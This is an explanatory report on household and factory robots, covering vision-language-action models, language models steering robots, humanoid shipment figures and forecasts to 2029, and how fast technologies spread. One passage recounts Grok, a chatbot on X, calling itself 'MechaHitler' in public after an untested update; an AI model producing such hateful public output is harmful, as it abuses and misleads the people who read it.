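Most of the laundry and kitchen results come from robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. Developers build and use one as follows:

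1. They start with a model that has already learned from text and images, so it can recognise a mug and interpret "put the mug in the sink".
2. They train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Usually a person steers the robot remotely while a computer stores what the cameras saw and how each joint moved.
3. They fine-tune it on a particular task. An operator demonstrates the task, often hundreds of times, and the model learns to predict the operator's next movement from the images.
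4. In use, the model receives fresh images, outputs a short series of movements, checks the new images and repeats.

With this method, a small error can put the gripper in a position that no demonstration covered, where the model's next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers reduce the problem by adding demonstrations, but hard tasks need a lot of them. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace shoes in an easy setup, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time.

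Many humanoids use two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. One plans the steps of a job, and the other, a vision-language-action model, carries them out.

Broad training seems to help robots. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned foundation model with models trained for one task each, in 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The foundation model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. But developers still have to fine-tune for the hardest tasks, and even then the robots aren't reliable enough to sell widely.

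### Why transfer is the main bottleneck

If a robot can't transfer what it has learned, somebody has to teach it every job in every new place. Physical Intelligence, a company that makes robot software, collected under nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks in one set of household challenges. Nine hours is trivial for a factory that will repeat a job for years, but teaching a robot a hundred household chores could take up to 900 hours, and some of the teaching would have to be repeated when the family replaced things like pans. A robot that can do only one job also has to compete with purpose-built machines, which usually do it better.

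Developers seldom test whether robots' skills transfer to new settings, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume they do unless a demonstration shows it. Scores on standard tests suggest transfer is weak. 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026) reports that leading models succeed more than 97% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of fixed simulated tasks. On tests with more varied scenes, one prominent model scored 47.4 out of 100 and another succeeded 53.9% of the time. These were different models on different tests, so the drop only roughly indicates how much ability models lose in new settings.

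The best evidence that robots can transfer skills to new homes comes from Physical Intelligence. The company trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and it tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. The robots were slow, and the company reported these results itself, but the results suggest that sufficiently varied training can let robots work in new homes, at least for tidying and folding. Nobody has shown this kind of transfer for cooking or for managing a whole kitchen.

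In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, predicted that robots would generalize well enough to do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from a spoken or written request. He thought this would take two to three years at best and five to ten at worst, so even his optimistic date falls between August 2028 and August 2029.

### Gemini Robotics and the Mercedes-Benz trial

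Google DeepMind released two generations of robot models in the second half of 2026. Results for the first, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely by task. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running it picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time but from the floor only 46%. With more dexterous hands, it tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and closed a ziplock bag in 40%.

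Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than its earlier model's, depending on the type of task. These gains are relative, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 80%. On individual tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox rose from zero to 93%, taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%, and brushing rubbish into a dustpan from zero to 52%. This is fast progress, but a household robot that still fails at a simple cleaning task nearly half the time is not ready for sale.

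The most practical result came from two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, one in Hungary and one in Germany. As 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes, an Apollo 2 humanoid from the American company Apptronik autonomously took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real line.

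The 96% success rate is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast it worked. If each bracket counts as one attempt and the robot handles one every 30 seconds, it would make about five mistakes an hour. At the 99.9% that some warehouse robots may achieve, it would make about one per eight-hour shift. A factory could use a robot with a 96% success rate if a person nearby could quickly fix its mistakes, but then the robot would not save a full worker's wage.

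### Language models that control robots

General-purpose language models, whose training is mostly unrelated to robots, have recently become serious rivals to specialised robot software. They had been poor at controlling robots shortly before, according to *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study from Anthropic. In the study, several models controlled simulated and real robots in different ways. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between zero and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. No model ever got a fallen humanoid to stand up.

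The models were also too slow to balance a robot on legs in real time. That takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command.

The language models did much better when they supervised a robot model that could already control a robot's movements. But on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the robot model alone, because the language models overrode good movements. The best language models did help on new tasks that the robot model could not do.

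In real offices, the models often lost track of where the robot was. None could steer a four-legged robot around a full circuit of hallways. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot rushing at the door.

Newer models do better. In Artificial Analysis's November trial of a simulated humanoid, each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But nearly every attempt at the dishwasher and laundry tasks failed. Unlike playing a toy piano, which requires accurate pointing, loading laundry requires gripping something soft that changes shape.

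Other tests showed the same gap between understanding and handling. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in a simulated contest in October, four leading language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at manipulation. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

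Cost and speed are further barriers. On real robots, the top language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing for each of the hardest tasks it completes, according to Playground. By comparison, a visit from a professional cleaner in the United States costs about $175 on average.

Both figures could fall quickly. Playground calculates that if the pace since September held for another year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of those tasks, taking three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter. The faster trend is based on three months of data, and most of the gain came from two models released eight days apart, so the slower projection is at least as credible. Specialised robot models are still improving at the slower pace.

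### Humanoids in homes

The best-known household humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reports that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and that the company planned to put the first ones in American homes in late 2026. It will not be fully autonomous at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot already on sale that is controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

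The $499 monthly subscription limits how much remote help 1X can afford. If an operator costs $15 an hour, the fee pays for about 33 hours a month, or just over an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X can sustain that price only if NEO soon does most of its chores alone or investors cover the difference. Families also have to accept a stranger looking around their home through the robot's cameras.

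NEO's software is a bigger obstacle than its body. Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their grip strength, but that it still lacks the reliable autonomy everyday chores require. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That finding predates the autumn's gains, but no later result comes close to reversing it. A NEO that needs an operator does not yet count as a general-purpose robot.

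### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots lack the data that made language models so capable. He put the gap at about 100,000 years. Round figures give much the same answer:

18 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 13.5 trillion words

13.5 trillion words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 56 billion minutes ≈ 107,000 years

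Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over one year. One person reading a large language model's training text without stopping would take over 90,000 times as long.

The comparison shows how scarce robot data is, but not how much robots need. An hour of robot movement contains different information from an hour of reading, and robot models start with much of what language models have learned from text and images. A four-year-old can pick up most household objects after only about 16,000 waking hours, although evolution gave the child a large head start.

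Companies have also sped up their data collection. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real-world handling data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, it would have around 270 years of data by the end of 2029, about 1/400 of the language model's reading time.

Simulation is one way to close the rest of the gap. A real robot can produce at most 24 hours of data a day, as *Simulation and Human Mocap* points out, but a developer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. The paper describes a method in which a person demonstrates a task through a headset, and software then creates many variations in a simulator, discards the failures and makes the images look realistic.

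The best evidence for simulation comes from whole-body movement. Skild AI's robots played soccer in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated practice against copies of themselves, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). They first practised drills modelled on human movement. Legs were already the most advanced part of a humanoid, though. In August, a Unitree robot that ran 100 metres in 12.41 seconds came last in its heat. Simulation helps less with hands, because cloth, friction and soft contact are hard to simulate accurately.

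Video could supply even more data, since people have filmed themselves doing almost every chore, though it doesn't record how hard their hands press. 1X uses a model trained to generate video, which predicts what should happen next and then computes the movements that would cause it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but that their use in robots is still at an early stage.

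Large fleets would provide the most realistic data. If operators remotely steered 10,000 home robots for two hours a day, the robots would record over 800 years of training demonstrations every year, in real kitchens and bedrooms. But a company has to sell or subsidize thousands of robots before they work well, and warehouse fleets mostly record the same few movements. Goldberg favors this route, and recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful for narrow jobs first, then learning from the data they collect. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

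The language models are also evidence against Goldberg's view, because they learned to control robots with comparatively little robot data. If they keep improving as fast as they did in the autumn, the data gap will matter much less than he expects. So far, though, they are weakest at delicate handling, where robot data is scarcest.

### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who dismissed Musk's humanoid forecast, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people handle objects largely by feel. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. He cites an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and roughly four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips.

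Brooks adds that AI mastered speech and images only after engineers spent decades learning to record them in a useful form. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. If he is right, a million hours of video would not teach a robot to use its hands well, because video leaves out touch, the most important information.

Robots have since done more without touch than many experts expected. The roboticist Benjie Holson created the "Humanoid Olympics", a set of 15 chores designed to require skills that robots lacked. Within months robots had done 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter guided only by cameras. Holson had thought both tasks would require a sense of force, and concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do.

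These results refute the claim that such tasks are impossible without touch, but they don't show that vision is enough for dependable work. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across the Olympic tasks, and they took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. Brooks would expect such a gap, because a person screwing in a bulb feels whether the threads have caught, although screwing in a bulb also requires more precise alignment than unscrewing one. Amazon built force sensors into Vulcan, one of the most reliable handling robots in use.

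Brooks's argument applies more to some chores than to others. A robot could move toys, carry laundry and fold towels with fairly clumsy hands, and these are the chores robots already do best. Cooking, repairs and care of the elderly require much finer control of force. Companies are starting to fit robots with hands that can record touch, like NEO's, but by 2029 robots will have at most a few years of such data to learn from.

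## How many robots could be built by 2029?

Manufacturers will probably ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If shipments then double every year, they will reach 400,000 in 2029, or 3.2 million if they double every six months. Neither pace would supply one in ten American homes, which would take about 13 million machines. Supplying one in ten American workplaces is physically possible, but factories would have to expand very quickly, and so far most buyers want humanoids for shows, research and recording training data.

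### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of the number of humanoid robots shipped or installed in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, as Chan reports in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 16,000, and the market-research company IDC counted nearly 18,000, according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026).

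Shipments have grown quickly since then. Counterpoint counted over 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

The trackers also disagree about 2026. For the first half of the year, the table combines figures from Counterpoint Research (2026), Smart Analytics Global in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), and IDC in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The highest total comes from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

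| Tracker | Total, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,300 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,400 |
| Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 | – | – | – |

IDC has the lowest figure for AgiBot and Unitree combined, but it counted more than twice as many robots from other makers as the other estimates did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about small makers. China alone had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and most are private companies, so outsiders have to estimate their sales.

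Trackers also have to decide what to count. Some makers sell small humanoids for education and companionship, such as NOETIX's Bumi, which costs less than $1,600. Each of these counts as one unit, the same as a full-sized machine from Matrix Robotics that costs about $99,000. Some trackers count shipments and others installations, and the investment bank Morgan Stanley leaves out robots that companies build for their own use.

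The mix of models also makes price trends hard to interpret. Koetsier reports that the average price in IDC's data fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But dividing IDC's 2025 revenue of $440 million by its 18,000 robots gives an average of only about $24,000. The average price therefore seems to have fallen sharply in late 2025 and then risen again, probably because buyers chose different models.

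### Who makes them and who buys them

IDC found that Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and customers in China bought about 78%. Several Chinese makers can already produce thousands a year. Omdia estimated that the American companies Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred in 2025.

This concentration is a problem for American buyers. TechRepublic reports that new US rules generally stop foreign-made advanced robots from getting the approval they need for import or sale, although older models can stay on the market and regulators may grant exceptions. IDC expects the rules to cut American humanoid revenue by as much as 58%, according to Ganglani's *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (2026). Unless the government relaxes the rules, American factories would have to make most of the robots that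 American homes and workplaces use.

In the first half of 2026, entertainment, data collection and research accounted for over 60% of shipments in Counterpoint's data. Guiding and serving customers made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%, so factories and warehouses received only about 4,000 humanoids in six months. IDC similarly put the combined share of research and education, performances and government data-collection centres at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

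Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, which seems to contradict both. Its "commercial" category probably includes robots that greet shoppers or are rented out for shows. Counterpoint found that shops, theme parks and other public places drove growth in the third quarter. The market is therefore moving beyond laboratories, but mostly into jobs where a robot's novelty is part of its value.

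Some people in the industry think makers can already build more humanoids than customers want. Matrix told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026, but it had only about 1,000 orders and had built a few hundred. Many Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, and the Chinese government warned of a possible bubble. However, IDC estimated that the industry had received more than 35,000 orders by the end of 2025, about twice the number it shipped that year, so at least some makers had a backlog.

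### Factory arms and robot vacuums

Humanoids are still a tiny part of robot production. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that in 2025 manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuums.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 4.7 million factory robots in operation at the end of 2024. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* cites federation figures of 204 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in North America and 267 in Western Europe. After six decades of industrial robots, North American factories have only about one for every 49 workers.

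Robot arms and vacuums are better evidence of how much factories can produce than of how fast production of a new product can grow. Annual production of arms takes about eight years to double because their market is mature. But companies make 33 million wheeled robots a year, which shows that they can mass-produce a robot once it is cheap and does something people want.

### What different growth rates would produce

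From 2022 to 2025, humanoid production doubled about every six months. In 2026 it is growing about threefold, or doubling roughly every seven months. The table starts from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and applies three growth rates. The last two columns use round figures of 2.3 billion households and 3.6 billion workers worldwide.

| Growth after 2026 | Built in 2029 | Total, 2026 to 2029 | Households per robot | Workers per robot |
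|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 400,000 | 750,000 | 3,100 | 4,800 |
| Triples every year | 1.35 million | 2 million | 1,150 | 1,800 |
| Doubles every six months | 3.2 million | 4.25 million | 540 | 850 |

Putting a humanoid robot in one in ten American homes would take about three times as many as the world would build at the fastest of these rates. Even putting one in 1% of homes would take 1.3 million robots, almost a third of that total.

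The workplace threshold is closer. Putting one robot in each of a tenth of American workplaces would take 800,000 robots, or 19% of the total in the bottom row. But customers outside China bought only about 22% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the United States is one of many markets in that share. Large factories and warehouses also tend to buy many robots each, so 800,000 robots would reach far fewer than 800,000 workplaces.

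These totals also overstate how many robots would be working at the end of 2029, since some would have broken or become obsolete. According to Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use.

Denain and Rivière doubt that the six-month doubling will last. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Laboratories and marketing departments have bought most of the humanoids so far, and they need a limited number. But makers have barely begun to automate production, so they could still cut costs if buyers found more uses for the robots.

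### Market forecasts

Most market forecasts are near or below the table's slowest row. The 2029 figures below assume steady growth from 2026 to each 2030 forecast. The starting point is 60,000 robots for Smart Analytics Global, which expects almost that many this year, and 50,000 for the others.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2030 | Implied for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Over 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 | 290,000 |
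| Morgan Stanley | 446,000, in China only | 260,000 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 1 million | 470,000 |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 3 million | 1.1 million |

Omdia expects annual shipments to pass one million in the early 2030s and reach about 2.6 million in 2035, according to Chan and to the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

All these forecasters have a reason to make the market look large. IDC, Omdia and Smart Analytics Global sell research to companies considering the market, Roland Berger advises manufacturers, and Morgan Stanley earns money when investors buy and sell shares.

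So far, though, forecasts of humanoid shipments have mostly been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 in 2030, but Counterpoint's count passed that number in September 2026. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast 1,000 for 2025, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of actual shipments. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) forecast 510,000 for 2030, and IDC raised this by about half five months later. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 humanoid sales in China that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and in June to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*.

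This record is a reason to take the tripling row seriously, even though no forecaster in the table expects the tripling to last. But forecasts of how the robots will be used look too optimistic. In January, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and car-making to account for 72% of installations in 2027. In its data for the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics made up 18%.

The growing market for small, cheap models makes shipment forecasts even less useful for judging how common capable robots will be. IDC raised its forecast partly because makers had started selling small humanoids to consumers for companionship and children's education. There could be a million humanoids by 2029 but few that can load a dishwasher. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years.

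### What a surge in demand could do

Market forecasts are based on fairly ordinary demand. Denain and Rivière instead ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They assume people still run the factories, so they leave out any help from superintelligence or robots that build robots.

They begin with past cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for complex goods. The table shows each year's factory output as a multiple of the previous year's.

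| Case | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 time | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 time | 1.7 times |

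In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They imagine a surge starting at the end of 2027, when they expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year. Growth at wartime rates would raise it to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The wartime comparison could overestimate or underestimate robot production. Wartime governments ordered car plants to make tanks and aircraft, and a peacetime government is unlikely to order them to make robots. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to private investors than a tank, so companies might spend more to remove obstacles to production.

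Denain and Rivière therefore also estimate the limits directly, starting with factories. In China, a company in a hurry can build a factory in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times the area of Tesla's Texas plant, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

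Most parts are plentiful. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories make each year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid design in the study has six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, common in elbows. With world production at about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, the limit is easy to work out:

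3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

The real limit is lower because other machines also use these parts. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

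Allowing for both limits, they conclude that makers could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would need unusually good luck.

Those rates are for the end of 2030. If production grew by the same percentage each year from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, it would reach about 770,000 a year by the end of 2029 on the way to 1.5 million, or about 2.7 million on the way to 10 million. The world would then have built roughly one to two million humanoids by the end of 2029. That is probably too high, because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories.

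The date of the surge matters more than its size. If it came at the end of 2028, the first new Chinese factories would open in mid-2029 at the earliest, and most new Western ones after the deadline. But a surge at the end of 2027 would require robots to master most manual work within about a year, and today's best still can't clean a whole kitchen. In the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for the end of 2030, household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but more slowly than most people and with occasional human help. Robots like that might sell well without causing a wartime-style surge.

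Manufacturers could also build general-purpose robots by putting two arms on a wheeled base. The 570,000 arms made in 2025 would be enough for 285,000 such robots if none went to other uses. Denain and Rivière think that in a surge, production of mature products like arms could double every 10 to 16 months. Two years of such growth would yield about 1 to 1.5 million pairs in total. Adding the humanoids brings the total to between 2 and 3.5 million robots worldwide, which might be enough for one in ten American workplaces but not for one in ten homes.

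### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Tesla has published more ambitious production targets than any other humanoid maker, and the deadlines for several have already passed. In March 2025, Musk told employees that the company hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and 50,000 in 2026. Counterpoint estimates that Tesla accounted for nearly 5% of installations in 2025, or about 800 robots, and Omdia's estimate is lower. Tesla's 2026 goal equals Counterpoint's forecast for the entire world, and by late October the company had only just started early production on its high-volume line in Fremont, California.

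The company has also delayed sales by two years over the past two and a half years. In April 2024, Musk said outside customers might get Optimus by the end of 2025. He now expects deliveries to start around the end of 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

Musk told investors in October that three things still need work:

- **The hands:** Fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant use. An Optimus engineer added that the custom gears may not yet be reliable.
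- **Durability:** The robot must not wear out after a month.
- **The AI:** Tesla has no large fleet of robots to collect data, as it does with its cars. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks.

The practice robots could make Tesla's production look healthy before it has any outside customers.

Tesla designed the Fremont line to build a million robots a year. Musk said that reaching this rate would take at least a year because parts of the design are still changing. If Tesla reached it by the end of 2028, it could build a million robots in 2029, more than twice what IDC's forecast implies for the whole world. It would also need many more gears than are made today, since Denain and Rivière calculate that current reducer production is enough for only half that many humanoids.

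A factory's planned capacity is a poor guide to its output. The American company Agility Robotics says it aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant, but the plant currently makes about 150 to 500. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027.

Chinese makers have a better record on volume. AgiBot, which started in February 2023, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, although it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half. But much of AgiBot's success comes from its X2, which is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. A show robot needs only simple hands and a short working day, whereas Tesla wants Optimus to do dangerous and repetitive factory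 jobs around the clock.

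## How long does a working technology take to become common?

Software can reach a tenth of adults within a year or two of its release. Driverless cars took 37 years to go from an early freeway demonstration to a public taxi service in San Francisco, and they are still spreading one city at a time. A superintelligence that appeared at the end of 2027 could be in ordinary use by the end of 2029 if its maker released it quickly and at a low price. Robots would have a small chance of reaching one in ten American workplaces by then, and almost no chance of reaching one in ten homes.

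### The diffusion argument

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to ordinary use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that it will be slow for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Such technologies can transform an economy, but they take decades to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three stages, each with its own speed:

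- **Invention:** Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation:** Companies turn the methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code.
- **Adoption:** People and organizations start using the products, then change how they work to get more out of them.

A laboratory can speed up invention without affecting adoption. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides include the example of factory electrification. Owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

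The stages also depend on each other, because developers can learn some things only once a technology is in use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares Waymo's cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of training. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, whereas Waymo spent about 20 years testing each stage of its cars' development on real roads.

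In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes roughly 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He thinks well-engineered software then takes roughly 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. His software example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Copying software costs almost nothing, but some businesses wait to see how it works for others, and some don't want to change their habits.

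### How the authors have answered 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the argument holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. This is a large exception, since a superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 would probably come from that kind of break.

But Narayanan doesn't think self-improving AI would transform the economy quickly either. He treats self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. For example, an AI could design a drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

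He also argues that AI's capability is improving much faster than its reliability. If an AI agent scores 70% on a test by always succeeding at the same tasks, a company can hand those tasks over to it. But if it might fail at any task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured both accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

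Narayanan also said in the talk that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. That looks wrong in hindsight, because OpenAI's fluid-flow proof came two months later. However, the proof is not evidence against slow diffusion, because proving a theorem doesn't depend on customers adopting a technology.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organizations to still limit how fast society changes. They also want to remove some of these limits, for instance by making drug testing faster. A government that badly wanted faster adoption could therefore shorten some of the delays.

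The strongest criticism is that companies can be much less careful than the argument assumes. The original essay says that safety concerns already slow the use of AI in high-stakes work, often through regulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with the case of Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X. In July 2025, an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler" in public. The example doesn't refute the claim about regulated work, because a social network's chatbot isn't regulated like a medical device. But it does show how quickly a company may release AI where regulation doesn't slow it, as in most office work.

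### Software: a billion users and small gains

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within its first year. Brooks's figure of 20 years is too long for a program that people can open on a phone they already own.

Most of this use is shallow, though. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, by Todd's figures. O'Reilly cites Narayanan's point that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of paying users used its more capable reasoning models on a given day in 2025. But habits can change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning by itself, in August 2025, and within days Altman reported that the shares had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of paying users.

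A billion people use AI, but it has not produced a productivity boom because it saves too little working time. If AI cuts the time for 5.7% of work tasks by a third, and those tasks take as much time as others, it saves 1.9% of all working time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, that is about 0.6% a year, which is hard to separate from ordinary ups and downs in productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

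Even programmers, who have adopted AI fastest, still have plenty to do. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of their work, with the rest spent deciding what to build and delivering and maintaining the result. If AI made the coding instant and changed nothing else, a project would finish 1.5 times as fast.

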